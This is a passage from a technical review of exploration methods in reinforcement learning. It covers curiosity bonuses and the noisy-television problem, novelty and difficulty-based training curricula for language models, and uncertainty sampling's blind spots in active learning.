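where g is the agent's prediction from screen x and action a, and φ(x′) is a representation of the screen that follows. With no other reward, the better of two versions still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent found 11 levels.

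But this error never goes away if the outcome is random, as with the slot machine's payouts, so the agent keeps earning a bonus from a television that shows static. Researchers had long discussed this noisy-television problem as a thought experiment. The effect did not appear in the ordinary games, so Burda and colleagues tested it in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically. Some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently given enough time, so the original result is weaker than the popular story in which the agent watches television for ever.

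Random network distillation does not completely avoid the trap, even though the current screen fully determines the target's output. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a 3D maze could watch a noisy television wherever it was, and random network distillation gave its highest bonuses for watching. This is probably because each random picture is a new input, for which the predictor has not yet learned the target's output. The agent using this method did no better than one with no novelty bonus.

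### Rewarding progress instead of error

Another remedy is nearly as old as the problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The agent earns a bonus for the fall in its prediction error, not for the error itself:

progress = ε(old model) − ε(new model)

where ε is the logarithm of the mean squared error. If an update cuts the error on a door from 4 to 1, the bonus is ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39. If the error on the television stays at 4, the bonus is zero.

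Progress is hard to measure. The formula requires the error of the model from before the latest update, and storing and running old copies takes a lot of memory and computation. A single comparison is also unreliable, because the old model may have guessed a random picture better by luck. Hou, An and Du (2025) prove in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that such a comparison can be negative even when the model has learned something. They train a second network to predict the previous model's average error in each situation, and use that prediction as the old error.

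The experiment compared several bonuses in a task where a car must rock its way up a hill. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that replaced its view with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of possible positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77 | 67 |
| Disagreement between several models | 91 | 61 |
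| Prediction error in learned features | 91 | 13 |
| Random network distillation | 46 | 28 |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but it covered less than two of the other methods without noise. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version was also smaller than the variation between its own runs. The case for it is strongest when an environment contains a lot of randomness in unknown places.

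### When something new looks familiar

Noise makes worthless experience look new. In a blind spot the opposite happens, and something the system badly needs to learn about looks familiar.

The elliptical bonus shows how. Suppose a system has seen one kind of case n times and now meets a different kind, whose representation has cosine similarity c with the first. A similarity of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. With λ = 1 and representations of length 1, the bonus for the new case is

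1 − c² × n/(n + 1)

After 99 cases of the first kind, an unrelated case earns a bonus of 1. The bonus is 0.20 for a case with a similarity of 0.9, 0.03 at 0.99, and 0.01 at 1. The colour-only classifier cannot distinguish a white dog from a white cat, so after 99 white cats, it mislabels the first white dog and gives it no higher a bonus than a hundredth white cat.

Predicting the raw next screen would expose distinctions that the system had missed, because the screen comes from the environment. But Burda and colleagues found that predicting pixels worked badly in every environment where they compared methods, probably because small irrelevant details dominate the error. Designers therefore predict features instead, which makes the system depend on its own representation again. Burda and colleagues also warn that features must be "sufficient", because an agent may get no reward for exploring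 what matters if the features drop important information. One popular method learns features by training a network to work out which action the agent took, but these features may leave out anything the agent cannot immediately affect.

Some methods discard information on purpose. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains the representations of neighbouring frames to be as similar as possible. All the television's random pictures should therefore end up near one point, where they are easy to predict and earn no bonus. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) goes further and argues for judging novelty in the features the agent uses to estimate reward, since other differences are irrelevant to the task. This saves effort when those features are good, but in a blind spot they are poor, and so is the novelty score based on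 them.

The evidence for this limit is suggestive but thin. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) describes a text game in which an agent must go west twice. After the first time, it should take a key and go east; after the second, it should put a bottle of shampoo in a chest. As the network's representations of the two moments moved closer together, the agent became more likely to go east the second time too. Rewarding the agent for keeping its actions varied cut failures from 45 to 3. This reward may have helped because it does not depend on recognising a situation as new, but the study did not test a novelty bonus.

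Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, come closer to a direct test. They tried to count how often a language model had used each kind of reasoning by converting each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and sorting the embeddings into cells. Most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were of little use for distinguishing them. Dai and colleagues blame the embeddings, though the solutions themselves may also have been similar. Neither study checked whether selecting by novelty leaves out the cases on which the system is confidently wrong.

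*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out a related gap. The two bonuses it examines score single observations, but in a partly hidden environment the right action depends on what came before. An agent may need to respond differently in a familiar room, and a score based only on the current view doesn't reflect that.

### Rewarding unusual solutions in language models

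A language model explores by writing different solutions to the same problem. Researchers usually measure the breadth of its search with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with success probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each 40% of the time. The first model has a higher average pass@1 (50% versus 40%), but its pass@16 is still 50%, while the second model's is almost 100%.

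Training on majority votes tends to produce the first kind of model. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, add novelty to the vote in a method called EVOL-RL. It compares the embedding of each solution with those of the other rollouts. A solution's novelty u is high if it differs from the others with the same majority or minority status and has no near-duplicate in the whole set. After scaling u to run from 0 to 1 within the majority and within the minority, the rewards are

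- 0.5 + 0.5u for a majority answer
- −1 + 0.5u for a minority answer
- −1 for a response without a valid answer.

Every majority answer therefore gets a higher reward than every minority answer. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, six give the wrong answer 12 and two give the right answer 15. If the novelty scores of the six are evenly spaced, their advantages run from +0.18 to +0.92. The more unusual correct rollout gets −1.29 and the other gets −2.03, whereas plain majority voting would give each −1.73. Novelty reduces the penalty on the more unusual correct solution, but the update still pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

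EVOL-RL also includes an entropy term, which rewards the model for keeping its word-by-word predictions spread out, and a change to the update rule that lets rare successes gain probability faster. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, after training without labels on two other problem sets. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 in per cent.

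| Training method | Trained on 500 MATH problems | Trained on 30 AIME 2024 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.5 / 30.0 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority vote alone | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 11.1 / 34.8 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy term | 14.7 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
| Full EVOL-RL | 16.1 / 41.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

The full method performs best in both columns, and an 8B model showed similar gains. How much novelty contributes depends on the training set. With the 30 AIME problems, most of the improvement remains without novelty, and the entropy term matters far more.

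The variety lasted to the end of these runs. Entropy and response length fell sharply at first under both majority voting and EVOL-RL, but under EVOL-RL they recovered and settled at a higher level. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one rollout was right on problems where the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on the MATH problems, that share fell from 45% to 38% under majority voting and rose from 45% to 56% under EVOL-RL. This is the best evidence that novelty helps with confident errors, by keeping the correct answer among the rollouts. But the reward does not identify that answer as correct, so something else has to overturn the majority.

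When an outside checker identifies the correct solutions, a novelty bonus can favour the unusual ones among them. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives only correct rollouts a bonus, equal to 1 minus their similarity to the closest earlier solution. It adds the bonus after GRPO has computed its advantages, so the model can learn to favour unusual solutions even when all eight rollouts in a group are correct, a case that would normally teach it nothing. For Qwen3-1.7B, this bonus alone raised average pass@1 on six maths benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed solutions from promising midpoints, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. Setting the novelty weight five times higher lowered these scores to 41.6% and 60.9%, below ordinary GRPO. The novelty signal stayed active through all 250 training steps.

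A checker also lets novelty act against confident errors directly. The bonus that Dai and colleagues settled on is the average surprise of a response under the model itself:

bonus = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ)

where π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to the t-th of T tokens. A cap keeps the bonus small enough that a wrong answer never earns a positive reward. Among wrong answers, the ones the model wrote most confidently get the smallest bonus, and so the heaviest net penalty. The method added about three points on AIME. If a majority vote replaced the checker, a unanimous wrong answer would count as correct and escape that penalty.

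Scoring novelty with the current model makes the standard shift as the model trains. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) avoids this by measuring surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Pass@32 on a hard set of olympiad problems rose from 23% to 36%, compared with 29% for the same training without the surprise bonus.

### New skill or new wording?

A model can receive a novelty bonus for rephrasing a solution it can already produce. *Rebellious Student* (2026) argues that embedding similarity and counts of repeated word sequences have this problem because they capture surface variation more than differences in reasoning. Results from Hu and colleagues support the criticism of word-sequence counts. Rewarding new four-word sequences gave nearly the same pass@1 as rewarding distant embeddings, but a pass@16 five points lower.

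Some of a gain in pass@k at large k can also come from more varied guesses rather than greater skill. Tuyls and colleagues added the elliptical bonus to GRPO, and their 7B model needed 80 attempts per AIME problem to match what ordinary GRPO achieved with 256. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find a given answer about 23% of the time in 256 attempts. Comparing the solutions themselves gives better evidence. After EVOL-RL training, a larger model judged that 22% of pairs of correct solutions used different mathematical approaches, up from 11% before, although the comparison covered only 51 pairs after training and 25 before.

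In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) give the strongest evidence against adding novelty to the reward. They gave correct rollouts a novelty bonus, measured by random network distillation on the model's internal activations, and used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, as the baseline. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.308 to 0.342 and the model gave more distinct answers, but pass@1 fell from 45.6% to 45.1% and pass@64 from 74.6% to 74.4%. Two other models also scored slightly lower on both pass@1 and pass@64. On tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, the bonus left models below their starting point, because a reward for correct maths does not reflect losses in other skills.

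This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who also used Qwen3-1.7B and rewarded only correct solutions. The different baselines may explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues started from plain GRPO, under which entropy collapsed. DAPO already includes a safeguard against that collapse, and in Punjwani and Goldblum's runs its entropy ended slightly above the untrained model's, so there was little narrowing for a novelty reward to correct.

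Punjwani and Goldblum still find a use for novelty. They train separate "explorer" models with the bonus, keep only the shortest correct solution to each problem, and fine-tune a "student" on those solutions before giving it ordinary reinforcement learning. Several rounds of this raised the student's pass@1 to 51.8% and its pass@64 to 83.0%, with the same number of reinforcement-learning updates as the baseline. The filter was essential. In a single-round test on AIME 2024, a student that learned from unfiltered solutions scored slightly below DAPO. Over the rounds, the students' solutions became more varied in method but less varied in wording.

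## How hard should the next problem be?

A language model in training usually works through an existing list of problems, so it has less need to explore than an agent in a maze. The open question is which problems it should try next. Most curricula now aim for problems of middling difficulty, which the model solves some of the time. The idea comes from education, where the "zone of proximal development" is the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A mathematical argument also supports it for models that learn from pass/fail rewards.

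Difficulty here means the model's success rate on a problem, and every experiment below checks rollouts against a trusted answer. Systems without trusted answers often use the agreement rate instead, which can be high even on a problem the model always gets wrong.

### Why the middle gives the strongest signal

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and gets a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average squared reward is also p, so the variance is

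Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail reward is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the success rate p is 0.5. Reinforcement learning compares successful rollouts with failed ones, and the variance measures how much their rewards differ.

In a toy model, a single parameter θ sets the success probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so plain reinforcement learning changes θ fastest at p = 0.5. GRPO multiplies this gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), the weight that Davis and Recht derived, which gives √(p(1 − p)). The result is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.22 at p = 0.05, so GRPO's extra weight on hard problems only partly makes up for their weaker gradient.

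Bae, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more general argument. They consider the best model that training could reach if it paid a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. They then state that the distance between the two models, measured as a KL divergence, is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). This inequality is not true in general. The exact distance is

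ln(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β

For p = 0.5 and β = 1, the exact distance is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The formula is a good approximation when β is large, but as β shrinks, the exact distance peaks at lower success rates. At β = 0.1, it is 6.7 for a problem with p = 0.1 and 4.3 for one with p = 0.5. A model has more room to improve on a problem it usually fails. The variance measures how clear a signal a few rollouts give, not how much the model could eventually learn from the problem.

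### Groups with identical rewards

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out. When this happens, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The last column of the table shows the average number of rollouts the model needs to produce both a right and a wrong answer, calculated with the formula 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

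| Success rate | Variance | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Rollouts until a right and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 3 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% | 10 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 8% | 100 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 |

A problem with a success rate of 0.001 that comes up ten times in training has a 92% chance of never producing an update. Larger groups help only a little. At a success rate of 0.01, using 16 rollouts raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 15%.

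These groups are uninformative only because GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage relative to the group average. Some methods use a fixed reference value instead, so eight wrong answers would all get a negative advantage. This discourages a mistake that the model makes every time, but gives no hint of the right answer.

### Filtering problems during training

The simplest response is to replace the useless groups. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this dynamic sampling. It works as follows:

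1. The system draws a batch of problems, and the model writes 16 rollouts for each.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known ones.
3. The system discards every problem on which all or none of the rollouts are correct, and puts the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, the system draws more problems and repeats these steps.
5. Once the buffer is full, the system computes the advantages and updates the model.

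Dynamic sampling increases the number of useful groups in each update. Without it, the model solves more of the problems on every attempt as training goes on, so fewer problems contribute and the updates become noisier. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of five changes raised a 32B Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. Training took about as long as before because fewer training steps offset the additional rollouts.

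Dynamic sampling can have greater drawbacks in other systems. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a system that judges image quality, 15.75% of GRPO's groups had zero advantage. Dynamic sampling eliminated them and slightly improved the results, but it used 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time per pass through the data, so the developers went back to GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, in a test with groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75 and dynamic sampling then held back further improvement.

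*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, that on hard problems dynamic sampling increases the average penalty on a wrong answer much more than the average reward for a right one. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 0.01, the penalty grows about 15-fold while the reward hardly changes. The paper concludes that the model mostly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen. But the advantages in each group add up to zero, so a single success is pushed up as much as the seven failures in its group are pushed down combined. The average penalty grows only because dynamic sampling removes the many groups in which every answer is wrong and none is penalized.

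Bae and colleagues also discard problems that would give only a little signal. Their system generates 16 rollouts per problem, starting with the problems it has tried least often, and keeps a problem only if its success rate falls within a chosen range. It continues until it has 16 problems for the update. The table shows the average score of a 3B model on five maths benchmarks.

| Success rates kept | Average score (%) |
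|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Filters that cut off only one end | 23.8 to 25.9 |

For a 7B model, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The narrowest range, tested on the 3B model, passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates. But it needed many more rollouts to fill each batch, so training took longer overall.

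Scores rise steadily as the range narrows, which supports preferring problems of middling difficulty. The smaller differences mean little, because one more correct answer on the 30 AIME problems adds 3.3 points to that benchmark and 0.7 to the average. The results for one-sided filters are odd, since discarding only the problems that the model always solves should not hurt. Bae and colleagues attribute these results to an imbalance between reinforcing good rollouts and penalising bad ones. But GRPO's advantages already balance within each group, so chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

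It also mattered when the success rates were measured. When the researchers used the starting model to select problems once, before training, keeping those with success rates of 0.2 to 0.8, the average was 26.3%, the same as for plain GRPO. Measuring during training with the same range gave 29.8%. The selected problems stayed at a success rate of about one half for the current model, but each new batch would have been harder for the starting model than the last. The fixed range thus produced a curriculum without anyone having to order the problems by difficulty.

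### Estimating difficulty from a single answer

Both filters use rollouts on problems that they then discard. In *UFO-RL*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to find problems of intermediate difficulty with less compute. They first tested whether training on such problems works best. Each of six models, ranging from 0.5B to 8B parameters, made 16 attempts at every training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The researchers sorted the problems by success rate, divided them into ten equal bins and trained each model separately on each bin. Results were generally best with the intermediate bins, worse with the hardest and worst with the easiest. Larger models coped better than smaller ones with hard problems.

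UFO-RL replaces the 16 rollouts with a confidence score, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the T tokens y₁ to y_T of one answer:

s = exp[(1/T) Σₜ ln P(yₜ)]

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has s = 0.71. The method then gives each problem a "fuzziness" score of 1 − (s − μ)², where μ is the average of s over all problems. It trains on the 10% with the highest scores, which are the problems where the model's confidence is closest to its average. Here are the results, in per cent, on GSM8K's test problems after training on GSM8K.

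| Model | All data | Middle 10% | Random 10% | Most confident 10% | Least confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 52.7 | 46.3 | 42.0 | 45.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.3 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 62.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 71.1 | 91.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 48.0 |

Training on the middle tenth works roughly as well as training on the full dataset for most models, though not for the smallest. Scoring was 39 to 185 times faster than sampling 16 answers, and training was 11 to 16 times faster than on all the data. A random tenth would shorten training by about as much, so the method's own contribution is its advantage over random selection, about one to four points on this test.

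Confidence is an imperfect substitute for the success rate. The similarity between the two measures ranged from 0.68 for the smallest model to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues define the score on an answer that the model generates, but they also say it needs no token-by-token generation, which would better fit a solution that is already written. If the answer is the model's own, a problem that the model gets wrong with confidence has a high s and looks mastered. The problem then falls outside the middle tenth, so training never compares the model's answer with the trusted one.

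### When the hardest problems work best

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, also trained models on a tenth of GSM8K but reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They estimated each problem's success rate from five rollouts, then compared training on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, the tenth nearest the median and a random tenth, using the same number of updates for each. They also recorded the share of training steps in which the group had mixed rewards. Gains are in percentage points.

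| Training problems | Qwen3-4B: gain | Qwen3-4B: mixed steps | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: mixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% | 3.5 | 4% | 36.5 | 21% |
| Medium 10% | 26.7 | 25% | 39.4 | 42% |
| Hardest 10% | 34.2 | 34% | 40.3 | 55% |
| Random 10% | 29.5 | 19% | 39.4 | 39% |

Training on the hardest problems produced the largest gains for all four models tested on GSM8K. These problems also gave the most mixed groups, meaning groups whose rewards were not all identical. Each step used only one problem, so the model learned nothing from a step whose group had identical rewards. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-4B learned something in only about one step in 27. Across models and subsets, the share of mixed steps accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains. Other factors also mattered, since random problems improved Qwen3-4B more than medium ones did, with fewer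 mixed steps. On a set of 15 AIME problems, only training on the hardest subset improved on the untrained model's score, and only by one problem.

The disagreement with UFO-RL is therefore smaller than the titles suggest. Part of it comes from treating the middle of a difficulty ranking as a 50% success rate. In the UFO-RL experiment, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76% of the GSM8K problems more than 85% of the time, so the middle of its ranking contained problems it had nearly mastered. The 0.5B model failed all 16 attempts on 16% of the problems, so its hardest tenth contained only problems it had never solved. The hardest tenth of the same dataset can be useful to a strong model and nearly useless to a weak one.

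It also matters why a problem is hard. Pikus and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B had a success rate below 25% on 41% of a sample of 1,000 GSM8K problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the older Qwen2.5-7B had a success rate below 15% on only 3% of GSM8K problems. Grade-school maths is unlikely to be that hard for the newer model, so many of its failures were probably answers that hit a length limit or had the wrong format, which training can correct quickly.

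In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), the share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6% when the response limit for one model rose from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. In another test, switching to a different model moved 32% of 15,470 problems between the never-solved, sometimes-solved and always-solved groups.

Two other experiments support using harder problems only if the model can occasionally solve them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that adding harder problems almost always helped as long as the starting model could occasionally solve them. Training on problems it had never solved gave unstable results that varied with the model and the benchmark. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares models trained on easy, medium or hard programming problems, with 3,036 problems in each set. Easy problems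 gave the fastest early gains, medium ones gave equal or better results overall, and hard ones led to much slower learning because correct solutions were rare.

### Problems the model never solves

A filter for middling difficulty can exclude a large part of a dataset. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct tried the problems in DAPO's training set 32 times each, more than half of them produced no correct rollout, according to Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*. One might hope that practice on easier problems would eventually bring these within reach. Qu and colleagues tested this on problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. (Such a record is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%.)

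They combined 256 of these hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but it then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. In a smaller test with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning on the hard problem considerably. They attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving the model where it already earns rewards, which holds back progress elsewhere. Adding an entropy bonus to make the model try more varied solutions did not help either.

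Their method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), gives the model the beginning of a correct solution. For each hard problem, the researchers take a solution written by a person or another outside source, try beginnings of several lengths, and choose the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a beginning of random length, less than a quarter of the solution. Half the training problems come with this help. The model never trains to reproduce the given text, and it earns reward only for correct final answers.

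Practising with hints can improve a model's performance without them because the model often restates the hint's steps as it reasons, and so learns to continue from points it could also reach by itself. Qu and colleagues tested this explanation by instructing the model not to repeat or rephrase anything in the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes the underlying risk that training only on problems with hints optimises a different task from the one the model will face.

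POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard reinforcement learning, measured by pass@16. On recent competition problems, it raised pass@1 from the untrained model's 48% to as much as 58%, and pass@16 from 77% to 83%. Because the baseline is the untrained model, these gains on competition problems include the benefit of standard reinforcement learning.

Hints matter for confident errors because difficulty filters remove those cases. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 16 rollouts, the trusted answer exposes the mistake, but the system discards the problem because the success rate is zero. A hint can lead to a first correct rollout, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. But someone outside the system must already know how to solve the problem, not just the final answer.

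### Problems the model has mastered

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that models trained on a full range of problems mainly improve on those that were already easy for them. Training only on hard problems helped a model solve new problems and raised pass@k, but over long runs the model gradually forgot easy ones and its average accuracy fell. Whether hard or medium-difficulty problems look better can therefore depend on whether researchers report pass@k or pass@1.

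Dynamic sampling offers some protection against forgetting because it keeps testing mastered problems whenever they come up. If the success rate on one slips from 100% to 95%, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of including a failure, which would return the problem to training. With an upper limit of 70% on the success rate, the system would usually discard the problem even if its rate had dropped to 80%. A subset chosen before training, such as UFO-RL's middle tenth, leaves the other problems unchecked.

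Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* that too much emphasis on the most valuable data may weaken learning on rare cases. Occasionally retesting mastered problems, as Fatemi does with never-solved ones, would reveal forgetting, though some of the rollouts would teach the model nothing.

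## Why can a learner that asks only about uncertain cases stay confidently wrong?

Most of the curricula above could check a model's attempts against a trusted answer before deciding what to train on. Active learning can't, because nobody supplies the answer until the learner asks for it. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, selects for labeling the samples closest to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from one class to another, and treats distance from that boundary as confidence.

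A line with one unknown threshold shows the appeal of this rule. Suppose every point to the left of the threshold is labeled − and every point to the right is labeled +. As Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning*, finding the threshold to within a millionth of the data takes about a million random labels. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs about 20, because each answer halves the range and 2²⁰ is roughly a million. But an answer can rule out half the range only because a single threshold separates the two labels perfectly.

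### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which no threshold fits perfectly. The classifier must still predict − to the left of one threshold and + to the right. The data lie in four groups, from left to right:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| True label | − | + | − in the left half, + in the right half | + |

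The error depends on where the threshold falls:

| Position of the threshold | Error from group 2 | Error from group 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups 1 and 2 (w*) | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Between groups 2 and 3 | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Middle of group 3 (w) | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Between groups 3 and 4 | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

The learner starts with a few random labels. If there are ten, the chance that they all come from the two large outer groups is 35%. When that happens, the learner places its boundary about halfway between those groups, inside group 3. The nearest unlabelled points are also in group 3, so the learner keeps asking about them and adjusting the boundary slightly. The boundary eventually settles at w, which has an error of 5%, although w* would give 2.5%.

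More labels don't help, because they all come from group 3. In a pool of 100,000 samples, the learner would ask about all 5,000 points in that group before asking about any others, and with unlimited data it would never get to the other groups. Every label it collects is correct, and the threshold w fits all of them, so the learner makes no errors on its training data.

Group 2 is a blind spot. The learner predicts − for all of it and is more confident about it than about anything in group 3, because group 2 is further from the boundary. A single starting label in group 2, with none in group 3, would have put the boundary between groups 1 and 2 and led the learner to w*.

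A more flexible classifier can fail in the same way. *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with three clusters in a row, A, B and C, where A and C belong to one class and B to the other. If the starting labels come only from A and B, the learner draws a boundary between them. C lies beyond B, far from that boundary, so the learner confidently assigns it to B's class. Even a classifier that could draw a second boundary between B and C has no label from C that would lead it to do so.

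### Missed clusters in text

This problem first became known from work on sorting news articles. A topic such as sport can contain several clusters of articles with few words in common, and active learning can overlook some of these clusters entirely. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) call this the "missed cluster effect" in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. They cite their finding from the previous year that, after 100 rounds of active learning on a Reuters news collection, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters.

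In one news category, a classifier trained on all the labels found 77% of the relevant documents. A classifier trained through 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling found only 54%, although 83% of the documents it selected were relevant. Someone who checked only the selected documents would have thought this classifier was doing well.

Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried to reach the missing clusters through shared vocabulary. After 50 ordinary rounds, their method picks ten words that are unusually common in the labelled documents, then considers only documents that contain at least one of them. In the category above, relevant documents were about 15 times as common in this subset as in the whole pool, and the classifier had wrongly rejected most of them. The share of relevant documents found rose by about 28%, to roughly 69%. Across 43 categories, the average relative gain was only 5%, with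 no gain in the smallest categories.

The learner's own data also don't reliably show whether a cluster is missing. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, point out that the bias in an actively chosen training set makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a class at all. They present evidence that no general and efficient method can remove this bias and correctly identify which classes the classifier has learned.

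A learner may still find a missed class by accident. Tomanek and colleagues tested this on a task where a model marks names and technical terms in text. They built a collection in which words for one type of term were about nine times as common as words in people's names, and the two never appeared in the same sentence. They started the learner on 20 sentences that contained neither. The learner ignored people's names for more than 4,000 labelled words in one run that selected individual words, and for almost 30,000 in another that selected whole sentences. It was overconfident about the missing class during that time, but learned it quickly after coming across some examples.

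Selecting whole sentences worked better in two real collections, where 26% and 31% of the sentences with the more common class also contained the rarer one. A person who labelled a sentence because of one uncertain word therefore often also labelled examples of the neglected class that the learner had not selected.

### Following the error rate into a valley

*Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) explains why the starting labels matter so much. The zero-one loss counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Training can't minimise this loss directly because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no predictions in the training set, which makes the gradient zero. It therefore minimises a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss. Even with this substitute, uncertainty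 sampling makes the system descend the zero-one loss.

1. When the learner adds one labelled sample and retrains, its parameters shift approximately in the direction that reduces that sample's loss.
2. Uncertainty sampling adds only samples near the boundary, where the substitute loss has almost the same slope for all of them. Each new label therefore pushes the boundary with about the same force, towards classifying that sample correctly.
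3. A small shift of the boundary changes the error rate only through the samples that the boundary crosses. These are the same kind of samples that the learner has been adding.
4. The average push from new labels therefore moves the boundary in the direction that lowers the error rate for the whole population.

In symbols,

E[∇ℓ(z, θ)] = η ∇Z_r(θ)

where z is a sample chosen by the rule, θ stands for the parameters, and η is a positive number. Z_r is the error rate, smoothed over a band around the boundary whose width depends on r. The equation is exact for losses that are straight lines close to the boundary, and holds approximately for the logistic loss.

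The error rate can have several valleys, and a learner that only moves downhill can get stuck in a shallow one. In the example with four groups, w lies in a valley where the error is 5%. To reach w*, the threshold would have to move left through a region where the error is 7.5%, but every label near w pushes the threshold back. For a linear classifier, the logistic loss has only one valley, so a learner with enough random labels ends up in about the same place wherever it starts. But the bottom of that valley may not be where the error rate is lowest.

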